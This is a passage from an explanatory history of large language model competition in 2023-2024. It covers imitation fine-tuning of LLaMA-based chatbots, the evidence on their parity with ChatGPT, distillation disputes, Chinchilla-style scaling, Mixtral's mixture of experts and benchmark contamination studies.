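Sernau argued that open developers were making progress in weeks where Google took months, and were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, the size of its PaLM model. Because anyone with an idea could make a low-rank update for about $100 and build on other people's updates, he expected small models to overtake large ones that took months to retrain. He thought Google's models had "a slight edge" in quality but that the best open ones were largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. He concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free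 one was about as good, and that Google should publish the weights of some of its smaller models.

He also drew an analogy with Stable Diffusion. In both cases, he wrote, more efficient training had produced a good, publicly available model, and low-rank adaptation then let individuals improve it cheaply. With images, this led to a wave of new tools and products, while DALL-E became "increasingly irrelevant". Sernau left open whether the same would happen with language models.

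The memo became well known as a Google document, but Patel and Ahmad introduced it as "only the opinion of a Google employee, not the entire firm". They added that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

Sernau was right about how fast tinkerers were making progress. According to Willison, LLaMA took 26 seconds per token on a Pixel 6 phone in mid-March. By early May, people were running models on the same phone at five tokens per second. But Sernau's cost comparison is misleading, because the $100 covered only fine-tuning, while the $10 million presumably included pretraining.

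The analogy is also imperfect because Stable Diffusion started closer to the leading model than LLaMA did. Its developers had pretrained a model that came close to DALL-E 2 in photorealism before anyone began to modify it, while LLaMA-13B only roughly matched GPT-3, and ChatGPT was already much better than GPT-3. The analogy became weaker even for images five months after the memo appeared, when DALL-E 3 moved well ahead of the open models in prompt following.

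Sernau's advice depended mostly on quality. If ChatGPT was still clearly better than the open chatbots, customers had a reason to pay for it.

### How the developers measured parity

Taori and colleagues had five of the student authors compare answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could easily have been anywhere from 43 to 58 percent. The test questions were mostly everyday requests, such as writing an email or social media post.

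LMSYS used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna. GPT-4 helped write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, estimation problems and programming. For each question, it then received two chatbots' answers together and scored each out of ten. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, which is the source of the claim in Vicuna's announcement that it had reached "90%" of ChatGPT's quality.

That percentage means little, because GPT-4 gave every chatbot generous scores. When it compared the original LLaMA-13B with Vicuna, LLaMA received 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives LLaMA about 68 percent of ChatGPT's quality, although it often failed to do what the user asked. Vicuna's total on the same 80 questions also ranged from 638 to 704, depending on its opponent. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good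 at judging mathematics and programming.

Koala's developers had people compare it with ChatGPT instead. Users slightly preferred ChatGPT, but more than half the time they either preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau wrote in a heading that real humans can't tell the two apart, but this result doesn't show that. Koala would also have won or tied more than half the time if users had preferred ChatGPT in 45 percent of cases, Koala in 25 percent, and neither in 30 percent.

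The first draft of Open Assistant's paper reported the closest result, with people preferring its Pythia version to ChatGPT's model in 48.3 percent of comparisons. Heise's *OpenAssistant* explains that the figure falls to about 40 percent without a few unusually favourable examples, and that people probably preferred Open Assistant partly because it refused fewer requests. Jeremy Howard, the founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, also criticised the claim of parity.

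A larger human test soon produced less favorable results. In the Chatbot Arena, a website that LMSYS opened that spring, visitors ask two anonymous chatbots their own questions and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) is based on 13,000 votes from 24 April to 8 May. The last column is calculated from the ratings using the Elo formula.

| Model | Elo score | Expected wins against GPT-3.5-turbo |
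|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT's model) | 1155 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 1083 | 40% |
| Koala-13B | 1022 | 32% |
| Open Assistant (Pythia-12B) | 928 | 21% |
| Alpaca-13B | 904 | 19% |
| LLaMA-13B | 826 | 13% |

Open Assistant's 21 percent is far below the 48.3 percent in its draft paper. Vicuna did best of the four. LMSYS both built Vicuna and ran the contest, but the voters didn't know which model they were judging. Each pair of models received fewer than 200 votes on average, so small differences between ratings are uncertain.

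The Arena results show that fine-tuning helped. Vicuna, Koala and the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca are all fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-13B, and people preferred all three to the original. The ratings imply that Vicuna would beat LLaMA-13B 81 percent of the time.

### A controlled test of imitation

In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how much ability such fine-tuning transfers. Its eight authors included all seven of Koala's developers, who were questioning their own earlier result.

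They trained a series of imitation models, varying one thing at a time. They started with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, and trained them on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT conversations that people had made public, mostly on ShareGPT.

In the first test, a human comparison of the usual kind, about 70 paid raters compared imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding training data improved the ratings at first but then hardly changed them.

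The researchers then ran standard benchmarks, using MMLU for general knowledge and problem solving, HumanEval for short programming tasks and Natural Questions for facts found in Wikipedia. On all three, the models trained on broad ChatGPT data did no better than the LLaMA or GPT-2 models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger starting model improved scores steadily on every test, while adding more conversations did not help.

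A second experiment had a different result. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs similar to ten from Natural Questions, then fine-tuned LLaMA on the generated pairs alone. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |
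| *ChatGPT itself* | *31* | *31* |

Training on the narrow data closed 36 percent of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7-billion-parameter model and 64 percent for the larger one, while training on the broad data widened the gap. Imitation could therefore improve a particular skill even in these small models, but it did not give them ChatGPT's broader abilities.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Meta pretrained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as in the largest imitation dataset. Training LLaMA on a ChatGPT answer that contains a fact it never learned may even do harm, because it learns to answer confidently when it can only guess.

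Open Assistant's scores support the same conclusion, though volunteers wrote its data. LLaMA's 33-billion-parameter model, often called LLaMA-30B, solved 21.7 percent of HumanEval's tasks in Meta's own test. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) later reported 20 percent for the model after fine-tuning on the volunteers' messages, and 72 percent for ChatGPT. The two tests may have differed in details, but there is no sign that fine-tuning improved the score. This suggests that the limit applies to small amounts of general fine-tuning data, whoever writes it.

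Gudibande and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about moats from Sernau. They argued that a company that relies on someone else's pretrained model and its own fine-tuning data is easy to copy, while a company with a much better pretrained model can keep its lead. Their experiments support this only for the conditions of early 2023. They included no starting model above 13 billion parameters and relied on simply copying answers. The researchers noted that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, or a more careful choice of questions might work better. ChatGPT's scores could also have been too high if OpenAI's training data contained some of the test questions.

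### Why the raters were misled

The imitation models had learned what a good answer looks like. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. As an upper limit, they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| | LLaMA | Imitation model, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
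| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures, the imitation model's answers were almost as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's own answers were to each other. In one example, when asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, both models gave an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

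A rater without specialist knowledge would have to look up each point to notice, and the raters were paid about $15 an hour and had no reason to spend long on an answer. The researchers had also sensibly removed programming questions from the human test, because the raters could not check them reliably, but this excluded one of the areas where the imitation models were weakest.

GPT-4 was no more reliable as a judge. In Gudibande and colleagues' tests, its ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. This weakens the evidence from Vicuna's test in particular. *OpenAssistant Conversations* reports an extreme case in which a later model, a version of Falcon-40B fine-tuned on the volunteers' best conversations, scored 1192 on a chatbot rating taken from the Vicuna project, ahead of ChatGPT's 1110, but solved only 9 percent of the HumanEval tasks.

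Style still matters to users, who get more use from a chatbot that stays on the subject and organises its answers than from raw LLaMA. Such a chatbot may also get the facts right on easy questions. LMSYS noted that Vicuna could keep up with GPT-4 on many simple requests in the Arena. The imitation models also produced less toxic text, because they had learned from ChatGPT's answers to decline requests for it. Imitation had likewise improved the look of Openjourney's pictures but not the reasoning.

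### When imitation transfers ability

The narrow experiment on Natural Questions suggested that imitation works when the student model starts from a good base model and trains on many examples covering the specific skill. Both became easier to obtain after 2023, as Meta, Mistral AI and others released stronger open-weight models.

Reasoning models gave student models still more to learn from, because they write out the steps of a solution, while an ordinary answer to a mathematics problem may show little more than the result. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly by reinforcement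 learning, without R1's solutions.

This is a transfer of ability, since the answers are numbers that are either right or wrong and a confident tone doesn't raise the score. It is also more consistent with the findings of 2023 than it may seem, because Qwen-32B started out far stronger than LLaMA-13B, most of the examples concerned mathematics, programming and similar subjects, and DeepSeek had filtered out solutions with wrong answers. None of this gives a small model the factual knowledge of a large one.

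Gudibande and colleagues point out that a model trained only on another model's outputs can hardly become much better than that model. A developer can therefore use imitation to narrow the gap with a leader, but needs other methods to overtake it.

### The leading companies' complaints

By 2026 the leading American developers regarded imitation as a serious threat. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic objected that its competitors had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions to acquire abilities cheaply. It accepted distillation itself as "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own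 models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard practice in the industry begins.

The US government took up the complaint in September. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. They stated that DeepSeek had used American models' outputs to train both V3 and R1, and that the companies had tried to extract the models' written reasoning. At the end of the month, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). China had meanwhile threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

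Martindale also notes that companies can block direct access more easily than they can stop people from buying conversations from third parties. Vicuna's developers had also obtained their data from third parties, but ShareGPT's users had posted those conversations for free.

Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are about 230 times as many as the conversations used to train Vicuna in 2023. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 16 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues tried. Their finding that more data did not help is therefore weak evidence about campaigns this large, especially ones that target particular skills and start from strong models.

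But the benefit to the followers is harder to establish than the number of exchanges they collected. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and write that it significantly shortened their development times. The accusing companies also compete with the accused. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. R1 matched some of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. If the agencies are right, American models' outputs contributed to that, but it is unknown how much longer DeepSeek would have needed without them.

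## Open-weight models and the GPT-3.5 level, July 2023 to July 2024

The cheap chatbots of spring 2023 fell short of ChatGPT mainly because their underlying models were weak. Over the following year, Meta, the French start-up Mistral AI and several Chinese companies pretrained much stronger models and let people download them. The date at which one of these first matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, depends on the test. On multiple-choice exams, Llama 2 70B was about equal to it in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out. In user votes on chatbots' answers, Mixtral 8x7B matched it in December 2023, after about a year. On four tests that SemiAnalysis ran in 2026, no open-weight model matched it until July 2024, after almost 20 months.

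### Llama 2 against GPT-3.5

Meta released Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and, unlike with the first LLaMA, allowed commercial use. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) compared the largest version's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 in March 2023. The Llama model came close to GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but was far behind on the HumanEval programming tasks. The table adds two later models, Yi-34B from the Chinese start-up 01.AI and Mixtral 8x7B, with the scores their developers reported.

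| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | Yi-34B (late 2023) | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K | 57.1 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 29.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

All three were level with GPT-3.5 or ahead of it on the first two tests, and none of them matched it in programming.

### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Llama 2 70B is less than half the size of GPT-3 but scored 25 points higher on MMLU. Much of the improvement came from training on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used results from over 400 trained models to show that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. It estimated that a model with 67 billion parameters needs 1.5 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter, which people usually round to 20. The paper's own model,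 Chinchilla, used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and scored 67.6 percent on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0.

The ratio is approximate. One of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate it gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which makes

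$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{70 \times 10^{9}} \approx 29 \text{ tokens per parameter}$$

and a training compute of

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

Training Llama 2 70B took 2.7 times as much compute as training GPT-3. The run used 1.72 million A100-hours, about twice as many as OPT-175B. At the 2022 cloud prices used above, it would have cost between $3.2 million and $5 million.

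| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 91 | $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | $0.8 \times 10^{23}$ |

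The largest Llama 2 model was trained a little past the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest far past it. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that any of the models had stopped improving after two trillion tokens.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. The ratio leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A model half the size costs about half as much each time someone uses it, so going past the ratio is not necessarily wasteful.

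Size matters even more when people run a model on their own machines. According to *Yi* (2024), 01.AI chose 34 billion parameters so that its model would fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. At 4 bits each, 34 billion parameters take up 17 gigabytes, and 70 billion would take up 35. 01.AI trained the model on about three times as much text as it considered optimal for that size. With the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, it could have trained a model of about 73 billion parameters. By the Chinchilla rule, that model would have predicted text slightly better, but it would have needed twice as much compute to run and not fit on the card.

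### Mistral 7B

Mistral AI took the preference for small models further. Its team included Arthur Mensch, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA at Meta.

In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) compared their 7-billion-parameter model with Llama 2 rather than GPT-3.5. Their model outscored Llama 2 13B on every test in the paper. It scored 30.5 percent on HumanEval, slightly above the score Meta had reported for Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size. On MMLU it scored 60.1 percent, ten points below GPT-3.5.

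Mistral 7B performed as well as a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and comprehension tests, but only as well as one 1.9 times its size on tests of factual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its small number of parameters limits how many facts it can store. They did not publish the number of training tokens, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from training past the Chinchilla ratio and how much from better data.

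### Yi, Qwen and DeepSeek

Yi-34B had the most uneven results. It scored seven points above the figures 01.AI lists for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and ten above on GSM8K, but 16 below on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 25 below on HumanEval. 01.AI had deliberately put little mathematics and code into the pretraining data, expecting to add those skills later. *Yi* claims in its introduction that the model "can match GPT-3.5 in both performance and efficiency", but concedes in its discussion of results that open models still trail GPT-3.5 on various benchmarks, which fits the scores better.

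Alibaba released Qwen-72B at about the same time. Its model team, Qwen, reported pretraining it on more than three trillion tokens, or over 42 per parameter, and said it beat Llama 2 70B on every test and GPT-3.5 on seven out of ten. A tally like this depends on which tests the developer includes, and Alibaba's included exams in Chinese. On one of them, C-Eval, Yi-34B scored 81.4 percent, well above GPT-4's 69.9. A Chinese company has good reason to care about Chinese exams, but beating GPT-3.5 on them doesn't show that a model has caught up with it in general.

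DeepSeek, which released a 67-billion-parameter model in late 2023, ran an experiment like Hoffmann and colleagues'. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that DeepSeek tried ten combinations of model size and data at each of eight compute budgets. For ten times the compute, DeepSeek's formulas give a model 3.3 times as large and 3.0 times as much data, which is close to an equal split. The largest of these budgets was $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. A follower could therefore check the published rule with little compute before starting a full-sized run.

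### Mixtral's mixture of experts

A *mixture of experts* uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be larger than an ordinary model without needing more computation per token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mixtral, Mistral AI's second major model, does this. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has eight blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small matrix $W_g$, called the router. Processing a token in one layer takes three steps.

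1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, $x$, by $W_g$, which gives one score per expert.
2. The program keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
3. The two chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together using those weights.

If $g_i$ is the weight of expert $i$ and $E_i(x)$ its output, the result is

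$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top two}} g_i \, E_i(x).$$

The other six experts in that layer do not process that token. The next token, or the same token in the next layer, may go to a different pair.

The number of parameters in use follows from the published dimensions. An expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, and over 32 layers these add up to 5.64 billion. Another 1.6 billion parameters, mostly in the parts of the model that relate words to each other, process every token. In billions,

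$$\text{total} = 1.6 + 8 \times 5.64 \approx 46.7, \qquad \text{used per token} = 1.6 + 2 \times 5.64 \approx 12.9.$$

The name 8x7B suggests 56 billion, but the experts share the other 1.6 billion parameters, so those count only once.

Mixtral needs about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, less than a fifth of what Llama 2 70B needs. It still needs enough memory for all 47 billion parameters, because the next token may use any of its expert subnetworks. This design suits a company serving many users at once better than a person with one graphics card.

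The word "expert" is a little misleading. Jiang and colleagues found that the router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific articles written in LaTeX among the experts in almost the same way. The router seems to respond more to the form of a text than to its subject. For example, it tends to send the indentation in computer code to the same experts.

### Mixtral's claim to parity

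Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with GPT-3.5 on seven tests. Mixtral scored higher on five and slightly lower on the other two, so their claim that it "matches or outperforms" GPT-3.5 was a fair summary of the results. The choice of tests favoured Mixtral, though, because four of the seven were multiple-choice tests that barely distinguish the models. Llama 2 70B also beat GPT-3.5 or came within a tenth of a point of it on all four, yet its chat version scored only 6.86 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades chatbots' answers out of ten, compared with 8.32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.30 for Mixtral's chat version.

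Jiang and colleagues leave HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, out of their comparison of Mixtral with GPT-3.5. Elsewhere in the paper, where they compare Mixtral with the Llama models, they report a HumanEval score of 40.2 percent for Mixtral, eight points below OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 comparison does include MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, on which Mixtral leads by 60.7 to 52.2. But 01.AI lists GPT-3.5 at 61.4 on MBPP, which would erase the lead.

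The Chatbot Arena votes are better evidence, because Mistral AI neither chose the questions nor judged the answers. The table below shows the ratings on 22 December 2023, with the last column calculated using the Elo formula.

| Chatbot | Elo score | Expected wins against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1121 | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 1117 | – |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 1110 | 49% |
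| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1077 | 44% |

Arena voters therefore liked Mixtral and Yi about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Vicuna, the best of the cheap chatbots released in spring 2023, had an expected win rate of 40 percent against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The imitation experiments had shown that people judge chatbots on style as well as substance, so these votes don't establish whether Mixtral and Yi could also do the same work as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

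### The 2026 re-run

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis retested the old models and got much less favorable results. It ran most of the tests itself, using a fixed version of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and running the open-weight models with the software, hardware and settings from the time of their release. For the period from 2022 to 2024, it chose four tests: GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

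To keep an easy test from counting for more than a hard one, SemiAnalysis set the best result of the period on each test to 100 and scaled the others to match. A model that got 45 percent on a test where the best model got 90 would receive 50 points. The composite is the plain average of the four:

$$S = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} 100 \times \frac{s_i}{s_i^{\text{best}}}.$$

Llama 2 70B had a composite score of 39.9, just over half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. According to SemiAnalysis, Mixtral added momentum in December 2023 but did not close the gap. The gap closed in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was built to compete with GPT-4 and scored 86.

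Mixtral's reported parity and SemiAnalysis's result can both be true, mainly because OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Mixtral narrowly beat the 57.1 percent on GSM8K that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 in March. In September, *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) listed GPT-3.5 at 78.2 percent on GSM8K and 73.2 percent on HumanEval. Mixtral scored 20 points lower on GSM8K and 33 points lower on HumanEval, though some of the rise in GPT-3.5's scores may come from better prompts rather than a better model. The March figures are better for comparing Mixtral with ChatGPT as it was released in November 2022, and the later ones are better for comparing it with the GPT-3.5 Turbo available to customers in December 2023.

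The choice of tests also matters. SemiAnalysis left out the multiple-choice common-sense tests on which even Llama 2 had looked as good as GPT-3.5. It gave a quarter of the weight to HumanEval, the test on which every open-weight model in the first table was weakest.

Differences in how the testers ran the models account for some of the rest. Touvron and colleagues reported 56.8 percent for Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, 29.9 on HumanEval and 85.0 on TriviaQA. Dividing by the best model's score can only raise these numbers, so even with nothing at all on MMLU-Pro, Llama 2's composite should have been at least

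$$\frac{56.8 + 29.9 + 85.0}{4} \approx 42.9.$$

SemiAnalysis got 39.9, so Llama 2 must have scored lower on at least one test when SemiAnalysis ran it than when Meta did. One possible reason is that Meta included worked examples in its prompts (eight for GSM8K), which helps a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for conversation. On GSM8K alone, developers have published scores for Llama 2 70B of 53.6, 56.8, 63.3 and 69.6 percent. The highest comes from having the model solve each problem eight times and taking the most common answer.

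### Fresh arithmetic problems

Another possible explanation for the parity claims is contamination. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so the open-weight models could have learned its problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by giving models new problems of the same kind.

Scale AI, the data company that employed the researchers, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved it without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed all the checks. The team named this set GSM1k and kept it private.

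The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the GSM8K problems, and the evidence for that is good. People asked to pick out the one new problem from a set with four GSM8K problems were right 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have learned GSM8K, did about equally badly on both sets.

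Zhang and colleagues then gave each model both tests, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | GSM8K (public) | GSM1k (new) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
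| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B, fine-tuned) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |

The largest drop was eight points. Mistral AI's models and Microsoft's small Phi models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version, and Yi, Google's Gemma and Meta's CodeLlama showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The leading closed models showed hardly any drop. With about 1,200 problems, chance alone could produce a drop of three or four points in a single model, so the pattern across a model family is more convincing than the figure for Mixtral alone.

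Copied test questions are probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral Large, Mistral AI's biggest model, had no drop. They doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model only, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve the problems whether or not it has seen them.

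The study matters most for the late-2023 claims that rested on thin margins. Mixtral's reported lead over GPT-3.5 on GSM8K was 1.3 points, and its score dropped by more than twice that on new problems. Math-Shepherd had appeared well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo but was level with it on the new problems. That is still remarkable for a 7-billion-parameter model, though the result applies only to arithmetic.

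But learning the test explains little of the disagreement with SemiAnalysis. Under identical conditions, Mixtral scored 17 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo on the public problems and 19 points below it on the new ones. Anyone who tested the current version of GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of copying OpenAI's figures from March 2023 would have found the gap. GSM1k covers only arithmetic, so Yi's seven-point lead on MMLU, for example, remains unchecked.

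Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo before July 2024. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta released that April, solved 90 percent of the new problems, 15 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B then scored ten points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the composite, so a weaker model could have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier.

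## GPT-4 and its rivals, March 2023 to July 2024

OpenAI's best model was already GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 that July. Rivals took nine to sixteen months to match GPT-4. Google announced a roughly equal model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, but the public could not use it until February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Whether any rival caught up in 2023 depends on whether an announcement counts and on how one interprets Google's test results.

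These followers had far more money, chips and experienced engineers than EleutherAI or the makers of the cheap chatbots.

### GPT-4's lead in March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with the best language model from any other developer. The comparison with other developers' models leaves out those that OpenAI listed separately because they might have been tuned for particular tests.

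| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best other language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-3.5. Google's U-PaLM had scored about the same as GPT-3.5. Flan-PaLM, a Google model that had extra fine-tuning and is not in the table, had scored 75.2 percent, 11 points below GPT-4.

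The 35-point gain on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, is partly an artefact, because OpenAI put some of the test's practice problems into GPT-4's pretraining data and had the model write out its reasoning.

OpenAI also showed human raters both models' answers to 5,214 prompts from its users, and they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 percent. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 149 \text{ points},$$

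about twice the lead that ChatGPT's model had over Vicuna in the Chatbot Arena that May.

GPT-4's best-known result was on the American bar exam, where it scored 298 out of 400, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top tenth of test takers. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Martinez later reanalyzed the result and placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. The reanalysis changes how GPT-4 compares with people, but not its 85-point gain over GPT-3.5.

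OpenAI's head start was longer than the release dates suggest. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, or around 8 August 2022. When ChatGPT came out that November and other companies began to react, OpenAI had already had a much better model for almost four months.

### The followers of 2023

MMLU is the easiest test for comparing developers because most of them reported a score on it. The figures below come from the developers themselves or from Google's Gemini paper. "Five examples" means the prompt contained five solved questions, and "reasoning" means the model wrote out its steps before answering.

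| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after GPT-4 | MMLU | Prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 0 | 86.4 | five examples |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 2 | 78.4 | five examples |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 4 | 78.5 | five examples, reasoning |
| Grok-1 | xAI | November 2023 | 8 | 73.0 | five examples |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 8 | 79.6 | five examples |
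| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 9 | 83.7 | five examples |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 9 | 90.0 | 32 reasoning samples |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 12 | 86.8 | five examples |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 87.3 | five examples |

Between May and late November 2023, the best follower's score rose by only 1.2 points, and GPT-4 was still almost seven points ahead.

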